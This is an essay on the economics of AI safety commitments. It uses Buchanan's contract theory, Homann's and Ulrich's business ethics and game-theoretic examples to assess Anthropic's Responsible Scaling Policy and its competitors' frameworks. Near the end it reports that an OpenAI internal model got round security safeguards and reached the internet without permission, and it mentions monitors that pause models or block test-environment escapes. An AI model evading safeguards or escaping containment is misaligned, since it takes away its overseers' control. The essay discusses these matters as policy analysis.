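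Buchanan and Tullock recognised that their argument fails when one group is dominant and knows it. On economic grounds alone, such a group would never give weaker groups an equal say. They thought this exception mattered little as long as people could move between groups. A developer that expects its models to speed up its own research, and so widen its lead each year, does not expect such movement.

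### Disarmament between unequal parties

*The Limits of Liberty* does not assume this uncertainty. In *Constitutional Contract* (Buchanan, 1975), two people who know they are unequal share an island. Each can produce goods, guard his own stores and steal from the other. Eventually neither can gain by changing how he divides his effort among these activities, a state Buchanan calls the natural equilibrium. They have not agreed on anything, but each knows what to expect, so they have a base from which to bargain.

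Both parties would gain if they each put fewer resources into attack and defence, but neither would gain by cutting back alone. Their first contract is therefore mutual disarmament. Either can agree to it without accepting that the other deserves what he has. Similarly, a developer in second place could sign a joint limit on racing without conceding that the leader had earned its position.

Disarmament alone will not satisfy everyone. Somebody who produces little may live better by stealing than by working, so he would lose from an agreement that only ended theft. In Buchanan's model, the better producer can get him to agree by giving him some goods first. The producer is still better off, because he gives up less than he was losing to the thief.

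A desperate AI firm that has fallen behind resembles this thief in that its only advantage may be its willingness to skip precautions. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of winning 20 points by rushing and otherwise gets nothing, so its expected payoff is 2 points. If a safety rule would leave it with a secure niche worth 1 point, it will refuse to sign until someone adds more than 1 point. The leading firms could offer money, computing power or access to their safety research. Buchanan notes that the rules for later collective decisions can also serve as compensation, so a seat on the body that sets the standards might be enough. Compensating reckless firms, however, gives others a reason to look reckless.

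At the other extreme, one party is strong enough to eliminate the rest. Buchanan says it may offer something like a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. Even this counts as a contract in his framework, because both sides save the effort of fighting. A clear AI leader might likewise accept a rule only if it kept nearly all the gains. If it expects its rivals to disappear anyway, it may see no reason to sign.

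### Renegotiation

Buchanan does not expect the original terms to last. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* (Buchanan, 1975), A gets 10 units and B gets 2 in the natural equilibrium, and disarmament raises these to 15 and 7. Later, A comes to believe that the two are equally strong and that each would get 6 if the contract collapsed. B would then lose only 1 unit by breaking it, while A would lose 9. Buchanan suggests that A might willingly accept new terms of 13 and 9, giving up 2 units for greater security, since B would then lose 3 units if the contract collapsed.

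An agreement among AI developers could run into the same trouble. Suppose it limits how much computing power each company may use for training, in proportion to its use at signing. Once a smaller company has caught up with the leader in money and talent, it will want a larger share, and it can credibly threaten to leave. Fixed dates for revising the shares would make that threat less disruptive, though each company would then want to look as strong as possible at each revision.

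People who made a promise may also feel more bound by it than their successors do. Buchanan imagines a community where 0.001 per cent of behaviour breaks the agreed rules. When sons take over from their fathers, the figure rises to 0.01 per cent with the same enforcement. This can happen much faster in companies, because a new chief executive or owner may inherit a promise somebody else made.

Davies, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *A Contractarian View on Homann's Ethical Approach*, object that Homann assumes incentive-compatible rules without explaining how they would survive renegotiation and erosion. They propose testing rules by whether each party does at least as well inside the contract as outside it in all circumstances, and whether anyone could gain by misreporting those circumstances.

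The condition about misreporting is difficult to meet in AI because a developer knows more about its own model than any inspector does. If a company has to wait two months after reporting a dangerous capability but can release at once if it stays silent, the rule rewards firms for not looking for such capabilities. The authorities would have to reduce the burden of honest reporting, perhaps by letting the company release a restricted version, or make concealment riskier.

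### A sort of Gresham's law

Under Gresham's law, bad money drives out good because people spend worn coins and hoard full-weight ones when both buy the same goods. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, describe a "sort of Gresham's law" in human conduct. Where people can gain by self-seeking, a few self-seekers can put decent people at such a disadvantage that they stop acting decently. This is one reason to choose rules as if everyone were *Homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory, even though many people are better than that.

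Buchanan had already described how some people's conduct can burden everyone else in *The Limits of Liberty*. When one person takes up car theft, everyone's insurance and taxes go up. He also gives the example of American universities, where almost any group could invite almost any speaker in the 1950s. After some groups began to disrupt meetings in the 1960s, hosts had to consider in advance whom the dissidents would tolerate.

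Buchanan also uses the example of a capital stock to explain why good conduct is harder to restore than to lose. A stock of 100 units yields 10 a year. If the owner also consumes 10 units of the stock, he enjoys 20 that year, but the remaining 90 units yield only 9 a year afterward. To rebuild the stock, he must give up 10 units, more than he now earns in a year. Buchanan thinks that rules are even harder to replace, because their benefits grow as people learn to rely on them, so a new rule is worth less than an old one.

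Goetz Briefs's concept of marginal morality describes a similar decline among firms. Buchanan's arithmetic gives another reason to turn a good custom, such as testing every new model for three months, into a rule while companies still follow it.

### Who would punish a breach

With only two parties, each may keep an agreement because it expects the other to answer cheating with cheating. Buchanan argues that this restraint weakens as the group grows, and disappears once one member's behaviour no longer affects what the rest do. Frontier developers are few enough for retaliation to matter. But if they answer one company's carelessness with their own, the public is in more danger than after the original breach, so this industry particularly needs another way to punish breaches.

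Buchanan compares the state to an umpire whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. The umpire only enforces rules the boys have agreed on. Real societies have no complete outsider to appoint, so people have to choose an enforcer from among themselves, who has interests like theirs. In a community of a hundred, if B robs A, the other 98 have little direct reason to punish B. Competing companies, however, gain customers when a rival has to withdraw a product, so they would be eager to punish the rival and would make unreliable judges. Reluctance to punish is more likely to come from the governments and customers that use the rival's product.

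Buchanan calls this reluctance the punishment dilemma. Suppose that B has already broken the law and A must decide whether to punish him. Punishing B is unpleasant and lowers A's payoff by 2 points, while letting B go lowers it by only 1. A therefore lets B go, and because B foresaw this, the threat of punishment did not deter him.

The calculation changes if A decides before anyone has offended. A gains 4 points when B obeys the law and loses 2 when A has to punish B. If A expects a fixed penalty to deter two potential offenders out of three, the penalty is worth ⅔ × 4 − ⅓ × 2, or 2 points on average. With no penalty, everyone offends and A gets −1. On these figures, A should commit to the penalty if it deters more than one potential offender in six, even though A will regret the commitment each time it has to punish somebody. A penalty that deters only one in ten leaves A with −1.4, which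 is worse than having no penalty.

Suppose a regulator discovers that a developer skipped a required test on a model that hospitals and tax offices already use. Withdrawing the model would harm them, and the developer can still run the test late. Leniency looks sensible each time, and a developer that knows this may skip the test again. A licence that lapses automatically unless the developer files its results would help. Buchanan imagined a television set that explodes when a thief moves it, but thought modern attitudes would not allow it. An automatic lapse would meet less resistance, though a legislature could vote to extend the licence.

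More inspectors would also help. Buchanan suggests that catching five offenders out of ten instead of two might deter as many people as doubling a jail term from three months to six. Detection costs money, but it allows lighter penalties, which officials are more willing to impose. In the game with two developers, a high chance of detection, *p*, is probably easier to sustain than a high fine, *F*.

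In Buchanan's figures, a moderate penalty works best on people who respond readily to threats, and a severe one works best on people who hardly respond. He doubts, however, that anyone would agree in advance to a harsher penalty than others face for the same offence. A fine set as a share of turnover partly avoids this problem, because the same rule then costs a large developer more. People who might break a rule themselves, or be falsely accused of breaking it, also tend to prefer mild penalties, as drivers do for traffic offences. Developers would probably also prefer mild penalties for unsafe releases if they helped to set them.

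### Rules that need no umpire

Some rules hold without an outside enforcer. Minnameier (2025), in *The Economics of Morality and The Fabric of Social Sciences*, takes up the game theorist Ken Binmore's argument that a rule players can break lasts only if each of them does best by obeying it as long as the others do. Minnameier credits Buchanan and Vanberg with recognizing early that moral rules could work this way, with reputation as one of the sanctions.

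His example is the hawk-dove game. Two rivals want a prize worth 20, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −40. If both fight, each gets −10 on average. If only one is willing to fight, it gets 20 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 10. Suppose they adopt the rule that whoever arrives first may fight for the prize and the other must yield. If each is equally likely to arrive first, both average 10, and neither can do better by breaking the rule.

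Developers would be in a game like this if they believed that a joint rush would ruin them both and that falling behind would be less bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a firm prefers joint carelessness to being careful alone. If developers did see a joint rush as the worst outcome, a rule about who goes first might hold without outside enforcement. But such a rule can be stable and still very unequal. If the same developer arrived first every time, it would always get 20 and its rival nothing, and the rival would still yield because fighting would leave it with −10.

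### Consent, outsiders and fairness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the basic idea of social contract theories is that the agreement of everyone subject to an arrangement shows it to be legitimate, just or binding. A testing rule for AI applies to developers, but a failure of testing can harm anyone. If only the companies subject to the rule have to agree, the people who bear most of the risk have no say, and the companies leave those people's losses out when they calculate costs.

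Buchanan's contract includes every member of the community, so a deal among developers alone would not be a social contract in his sense. Citizens would have to be parties too, in practice through their legislature. Their bargaining power would depend on what they could do without an agreement, so voters who can ban a product or refuse permission for a data centre would have considerable bargaining power. A farmer in a country with no AI industry may face some of the same dangers but has nothing the developers need, and future generations are in an even weaker position.

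The farmer's case leads to the main objection to Buchanan's approach, that consent among the powerful does not make rules fair. Even when weaker parties sign, they may do so only because they have no better alternative, as with the slave contract. Econlib's *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty* points out that Buchanan, unlike other social contract theorists, does not assume that people bargain as equals.

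Buchanan replies that "we start from here" because the existing rights are the only ones there are, though he denies that this is praise for them. In his view, anyone who wants to impose a fairer distribution must explain who would impose it and where they got the right to do so. He also expects privileged people to give up some of their advantages before the order breaks down. Brennan and Buchanan's *Rules and Justice* (1985) adds that justice takes its meaning from the rules of a social order and is meaningless without reference to them.

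Asking who will impose the terms is a good challenge to anyone who trusts governments too easily, but it doesn't make an unequal bargain fair. Renegotiation helps only people who have become strong enough to threaten the existing order, and Buchanan concedes that a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights. If the terms depend on strength, developers that expect negotiations also have a reason to race beforehand. Appealing to existing rules is of limited use in AI, where people often disagree about what to do when no relevant rule exists.

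Starting from the status quo also determines who needs whose consent. If developers now have a right to release barely tested systems, the public must win their consent to a safety rule, perhaps by compensating them. If people already have a right not to face serious danger without their agreement, developers need the public's consent before they release systems that pose such a danger. Buchanan and Tullock define an external cost as a loss that existing law does not treat as a violation of the victim's rights. Their method can help two sides find a bargain once everyone knows who has which rights, but much of the disagreement about a new technology is over who has those rights.

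## The case for firms leading by example, and what AI developers' pledges came to

Frontier developers had no equivalent of a league in 2023 that could make a safety rule for all of them. That September, Anthropic announced a standard that it would keep whatever the others did, much as Don Awrey had vowed to wear a helmet after his teammate's injury. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out the safeguards it would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. Awrey went on playing without a helmet, whereas Anthropic kept to its policy for more than two years, with a few small lapses, before withdrawing the central promise in February 2026.

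### How one firm's standards could spread

People who want firms to lead by example argue that one firm's good conduct changes what the others can get away with. They seldom claim that it can make a whole industry safe. When a company tells legislators that a safeguard is impossible or ruinously expensive, they will find the claim hard to answer until a competitor has the safeguard running. Homann gave pioneers this role too. A written policy adds to the pressure, because lawmakers can borrow its wording and employees at other companies can ask why theirs has nothing like it.

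Amodei describes the race to the top as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices to the rest of the industry. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect among customers and in the media.

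A simple example shows why such pressure could last. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm 2 points, and a firm that has it takes recruits worth 2.5 points from a rival that does not. If neither firm A nor firm B has the safeguard, A gains half a point by adopting it. B loses 2.5 points and can win them back by spending 2, so it adopts the safeguard too. Neither firm now has any extra recruits, so each is 2 points worse off than at the start. But neither will drop the safeguard, because doing so would save 2 points and lose 2.5.

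The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the public benefits from it, just as buyers benefit when sellers cannot agree on high prices. But the race to the top should stop when a safeguard costs too much. If it costs 3 points and the other figures stay the same, neither firm adopts it, whatever the other does. We should therefore expect one firm's example to spread safeguards that cost little compared with the value of the staff and customers they attract, and to do much less to spread expensive ones.

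Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top, which draws its rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place.

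Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice the company is proud of, and a rival that hears about it will overestimate how much the practice matters. This doesn't harm safety at first, because a rival that wrongly believes a safeguard is worth 2.5 points will still adopt it. But it may drop the safeguard once it learns the truth.

### The policy of 2023

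The first RSP consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in considerable detail and left ASL-4 and above largely open, intending to define them when it knew more about the models that would need them.

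Anthropic's original commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, also said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. This resembles a licence that lapses unless the holder files its results. Anthropic set the penalty before any breach, when it was easier to be strict. Unlike a licence holder, though, Anthropic checked its own compliance and could change the terms.

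Anthropic (2026) later described four ways it had hoped the policy would help. Its staff would treat safeguards as launch requirements and so build them faster. Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or law. Each time a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate.

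Two of these hopes depended on people outside the industry, and the safeguards for the most dangerous models depended entirely on them. Anthropic was therefore always relying on more than its own example. In Homann's terms, the RSP was a stopgap whose contents would one day become part of the rules of competition.

### What had worked by February 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, it published its own assessment that the policy had made it build better safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 standard for releasing models, it had developed classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. This is good evidence that a commercial developer can run such a system.

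In the same month Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had exempted the company only from having to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at this level came mainly from the many users who might get round the safeguards, and hardly at all from the few employees who could steal a model. That may be right, but a company that sets its own standard can always find a good reason to change it.

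Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and that some companies built classifiers against biological weapons. This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes, because governments and researchers were also pressing all of the companies at the time. However, CA23, who calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), also thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

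Anthropic also credits the voluntary policies with informing early laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws began to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. So legislators adopted the practice of having a policy much more than the particular safeguards in it.

### What had not worked

It turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk made it hard to persuade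 anyone else.

Governments also moved slowly. In February the company said that the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.

The third difficulty was the standard. The American research institute RAND has graded the security of AI models by the attackers it would stop. Its highest grade, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic feared that the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be beyond any company acting alone. It could have solved the problem on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but says it rejected this because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

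### Version 3 and the collective action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave a different reason for the rewrite, one that order ethicists would recognise. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might become less safe.

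The new policy therefore lists, in two columns, the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals and those it believes the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that could help a person with basic scientific training make a known kind of weapon, the two columns are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ more as the dangers grow. If AI systems dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, pursue unusually ambitious security projects and publish its findings. Under the industry-wide column, a developer should give a strong argument that neither its own chief executive nor a team backed by a leading state could use its models to cause a catastrophe. This is the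 pattern to expect if a firm acting alone can adopt the 2-point safeguard but not the 3-point one.

The argument is sound to the extent that a developer stopping alone cannot prevent a disaster that any of its rivals could cause. But if each careless developer adds to the danger, one that stops still removes its own share. The claim that stopping would make matters worse holds only if the firm does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by pushing it forward, which Mowshowitz denies. According to Quartz, Anthropic repeated its view in June 2026, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. It wanted several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another.

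The policy does make it harder for the company to use this reasoning quietly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets requirements for when the risk from AI is high across the industry and Anthropic wants to proceed partly because its own systems add little to that risk. The company must then publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good proceeding would do, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve it. Homann let his bidder build the Brazilian plant without clean equipment on condition that it pressed for a law. Anthropic has imposed a similar condition on itself, but it must also publish its reasoning.

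### Promises that wait for rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating or dramatically speeding up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
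| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and to delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

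The table has no row for a close race against a rival that is careless or whose safety nobody can judge, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. In that situation, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

A promise to be careful if others are can do some good even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first game with two developers, joint care gave each of them 3 points, joint carelessness gave each 1, and a careful firm with a careless rival got 0. If A promises to copy whatever B does and keeps its word, B gets 3 by being careful and 1 by being careless, so B has a reason to be careful without the threat of a fine. But B has to trust A, which could still get 4 by breaking its word. If B thinks A will keep the promise with probability *t*, care is worth 3*t* to B and carelessness is worth 1, so B should be careful if *t* exceeds one third,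 which is half the trust a developer needed in the assurance game.

Anthropic's promise to match its rivals takes effect only when all the relevant ones are safe, so OpenAI cannot bring it into force by being careful if Google or a Chinese developer is not. Even if every rival is careful, Anthropic may lack strong evidence of it. If there are four careful rivals, and Anthropic has an independent 90 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it will have such evidence about all four only about 66 per cent of the time. Outside evaluators in every company would raise that figure more than any change in the wording of the promise.

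The promise to delay while in the lead can produce a delay only as long as the lead. CA23 forecasts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it was lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was less specific. In its February 2025 framework, it recommended measures for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

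The two clauses have different effects when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay until the company has confirmed that a competitor is careless, so uncertainty leaves them in place. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has strong evidence that its competitors are safe, so without that evidence it is free to proceed. However, OpenAI's clause also allows it to keep lowering its safeguards as the least careful developer does, provided it stays a little above that developer, much as Briefs thought standards decline.

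### Had Anthropic made a promise?

PC Gamer reported in its headline on version 3.0, in effect, that Anthropic had ditched its defining safety promise because keeping it was pointless while everyone else blazed ahead. Many people had understood the RSP as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic's own words support that reading. Its summary of the October 2024 version mentions "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In version 3.0, the company acknowledges that the earlier policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not its rivals did the same.

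Withdrawing a pledge is also a serious matter. If Amodei is right that some recruits turned down other employers because of policies like this, Anthropic had already gained from its promise. A rival that matched the policy could also feel misled, because it took on a burden that the leader then dropped.

Anthropic says in its defence that it had always called the RSP a living document, that nobody could have met the highest standards alone, and that it was more honest to say so early than to redefine the standards until they were easy. PC Gamer also overstates the change when it reports that the company replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language. Version 3.4 promises delays in two of the three situations above, and in April Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the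 risks of its models every three to six months and get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

These points show that the new policy is a serious document, but they don't answer the complaint about the old one. Freedom to pause isn't a commitment, because every company already has it. Much of the new policy consists of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and expressly says are not hard commitments. It has reached some of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. It had set that goal with "moderate confidence" of success, which is reasonable for a goal but would be rather low for a promise.

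The procedure for amendments matters more than any single clause. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes bound it more tightly, for example by letting the trust approve the choice of outside reviewers. But a competitor, recruit or legislator who relies on the RSP is relying on a text that Anthropic can rewrite on its own, which makes it a move in the vocabulary of order ethics, even though it looked like a rule.

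### How much of this did competition cause?

Even without rivals, Anthropic's tests would have been just as unclear, because it is hard to measure what a model could help somebody do. Anthropic would probably also have loosened some commitments, since a monopolist could have made the following changes for the same reasons. After the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that capabilities do not arrive in neat steps. By 2026 it found fixed lists of controls too rigid and replaced them with a duty to argue that a model is safe.

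A monopolist could not have stopped the best state hackers either, but under the old policy it would have had to wait until it could, and it would have lost some revenue but not its market position. Anthropic could not meet the higher standards because of technical difficulty, but competition was the reason it would no longer promise to stop until it met them. Politics is part of the competitive explanation, since a law that held every developer to the same standards would have removed most of the reason for the change.

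Briefs's merchant lowers his standards after a rival has undercut him, but Anthropic changed its promise before it had lost its place to a careless competitor, because it expected that it might. It wrote in version 3.0 of the RSP that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Firms are entitled to look ahead, but the RSP is therefore not a clear case of the market punishing a good firm. A company that had grown large and no longer wished to bind itself could use the same words, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

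### The threshold of November 2026

The first real test of the new clauses came within nine months. The policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Since July, Anthropic has considered that threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained before. Automated research must also plausibly explain much of the difference, and further acceleration must seem likely.

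Outsiders thought it was a close call whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible that models in use on 15 July had already done so, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The next day Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's work that the threshold had been crossed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private report, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July.

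On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner found the statement in an amended filing for the company's stock market listing, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. When it updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current one.

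The determination may not have triggered any promise to delay. The clauses in the appendix apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic could say that it expects to have one before it does. The filing doesn't identify the expected models or give dates for them. Even if one is imminent, the promise to delay while in the lead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of under a month. The promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about all of them. Neither clause was likely to apply in the situation Anthropic wrote it for, because the developers were closely matched and had limited knowledge of one another's work.

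### Restraint without a pledge

Anthropic still delayed its next model. Its most visible acts of restraint in 2026 had little to do with the wording of its policy. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

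This followed the if-then idea of 2023, in which a dangerous capability leads to a delay and then a safeguard. But the thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, with no separate entry for hacking. Anthropic therefore held back the model without a threshold in its written policy for the danger in question. The episode is encouraging about the company's conduct but is little evidence that its pledges are valuable. Anthropic also gave up less than it would have in a full delay, because selected organisations could use the model throughout, and a leading firm may be able to tolerate a two-month wait.

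OpenAI has also shown restraint. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. The two companies' safeguards also grew more alike. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff to worrying model behaviour and pauses the model if they don't deal with the alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Both companies were reacting to their own incidents, so neither was clearly following the other's example.

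When Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, its shares rose by roughly 7 per cent as the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Investors, who had owned the shares for less than two weeks, evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company. One price movement can't show more than that. Rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend, and some buyers may just have been relieved that the news was no worse.

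Responsible practices attract staff and supporters who can also turn against the company. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe laboratory, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut. They objected above all to the use of AI to build more capable AI. If recruits reward a firm for caution, as Amodei says, their departure should punish a firm that lacks it, and the November measures answered this complaint fairly directly. That is some evidence for the race to the top, although the pressure came from people who think Anthropic is losing that race.

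Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own, during which it can still do research with its older models. He leaves the other 46 to 76 days to legislation.

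## Critics who reject economism

In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to some safeguards unilaterally. Peter Ulrich, an economist who taught business ethics at the University of St. Gallen, has argued for decades that companies are too quick to say they have no choice. He agrees with order ethicists that markets need binding rules, but disagrees about where good rules come from and what firms are obliged to do until those rules exist.

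In *Integrative Economic Ethics* (published in German in 1997 and in English in 2008), Ulrich attacks what he calls economism, the belief that economic considerations stand on their own and take precedence over all others. He uses "economic determinism" for the view that ethics is impossible in business because competition leaves firms no choice, and "economic reductionism" for the view that ethics is unnecessary in business because the market already brings about what is morally right. Ulrich does not want to abolish markets. He calls his approach integrative because he wants to make ethics part of the idea of economic reason. His latest restatement, *Was ist integrativ an der Integrativen Wirtschaftsethik?* (2024), still starts from the aim of ending the separation between ethics and economic reason.

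### "The market forces us"

In the book chapter *‘Inherent necessity’ of competition?*, Ulrich (2008) mainly argues that strict necessity exists only under the laws of nature, and that people in a market act for reasons, which can be examined and rejected. A manager who cuts safety testing, for example, does it for a reason. When somebody presents a market condition as a compulsion, they have left out an intention of their own, and Ulrich calls the result a "subjective mental constraint".

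Suppose a developer earns a return of 10 per cent if it tests its models thoroughly and 14 per cent if it does not. If the owners insist on 12 per cent, the managers will report that the market rules out thorough testing. If the owners would accept 9 per cent, the managers could test thoroughly in the same market. Competition determines the returns available, but the owners choose the minimum they will accept, and thorough testing is ruled out only if that minimum is above 10 per cent.

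Ulrich (1995), in *Unternehmensethik und "Gewinnprinzip"* ("Corporate Ethics and the 'Profit Principle'"), calls it undisputed that competition puts pressure on firms, and treats how much room this leaves managers as an empirical question. He thinks management research has largely refuted the view that they have none, because a firm's choice of aims helps determine which constraints matter to it.

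The example also shows where his argument is weakest. A firm that earns less than its lenders charge will fail, whatever its owners would accept. And owners content with 9 per cent may sell to a buyer who expects 14. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Integrative Economic Ethics*, Ulrich gives investors, employees and consumers responsibilities as citizens, so the owners too must be able to justify the returns they demand. That seems right, but it moves the collective action problem from the firms to their shareholders, because one shareholder who accepts a lower return changes very little.

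### How much sacrifice a firm can be asked to make

If the market does not determine what a firm must do, someone has to ask what sacrifice can reasonably be expected of the firm. Ulrich and Homann both use the German word *Zumutbarkeit* for what can reasonably be expected.

Homann holds that a moral rule binds an individual only if institutions make it feasible to follow. Rogowski and Rechnitzer (2023) explain in *Karl Homann aus Perspektive kohärentistischer Wirtschaftsethik* that this is his economic reading of the old maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Where the law leaves gaps, he asks firms to do what they can short of economic ruin.

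Ulrich weighs a firm's interest in profit against the claims of the people its conduct affects. He considers profit a legitimate claim that may prevail but has no automatic priority. He draws on the philosopher Paul Lorenzen, who holds that a company that needs to make a profit can still see itself first of all as part of a republic, unlike a company whose only aim is the largest possible profit. Ulrich (1994), *Integrative Wirtschaftsethik als kritische Institutionenethik*, concludes that a firm must accept a competitive disadvantage if it would otherwise violate its moral duties to others. He admits that this raises difficult questions about what is reasonable, and rules out only excusing all firms in advance.

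The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer a tenth of its profit. That may be too much to ask if the safeguard prevents a few rude replies to users, but it is plainly not too much if it prevents deaths. Ulrich's answer changes with the stakes for other people, while Homann's limit, economic ruin, depends only on the firm's own position. Ulrich's view also seems to imply that a company has no claim to survive if it can do so only by violating people's basic rights.

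Ulrich gives no scale for this weighing, so two careful people could apply his test to the same six-week delay and disagree. But ruin is not a precise limit either, and Ulrich's test at least requires managers to explain what the delay would have done for everyone else.

### Profit as a moral duty

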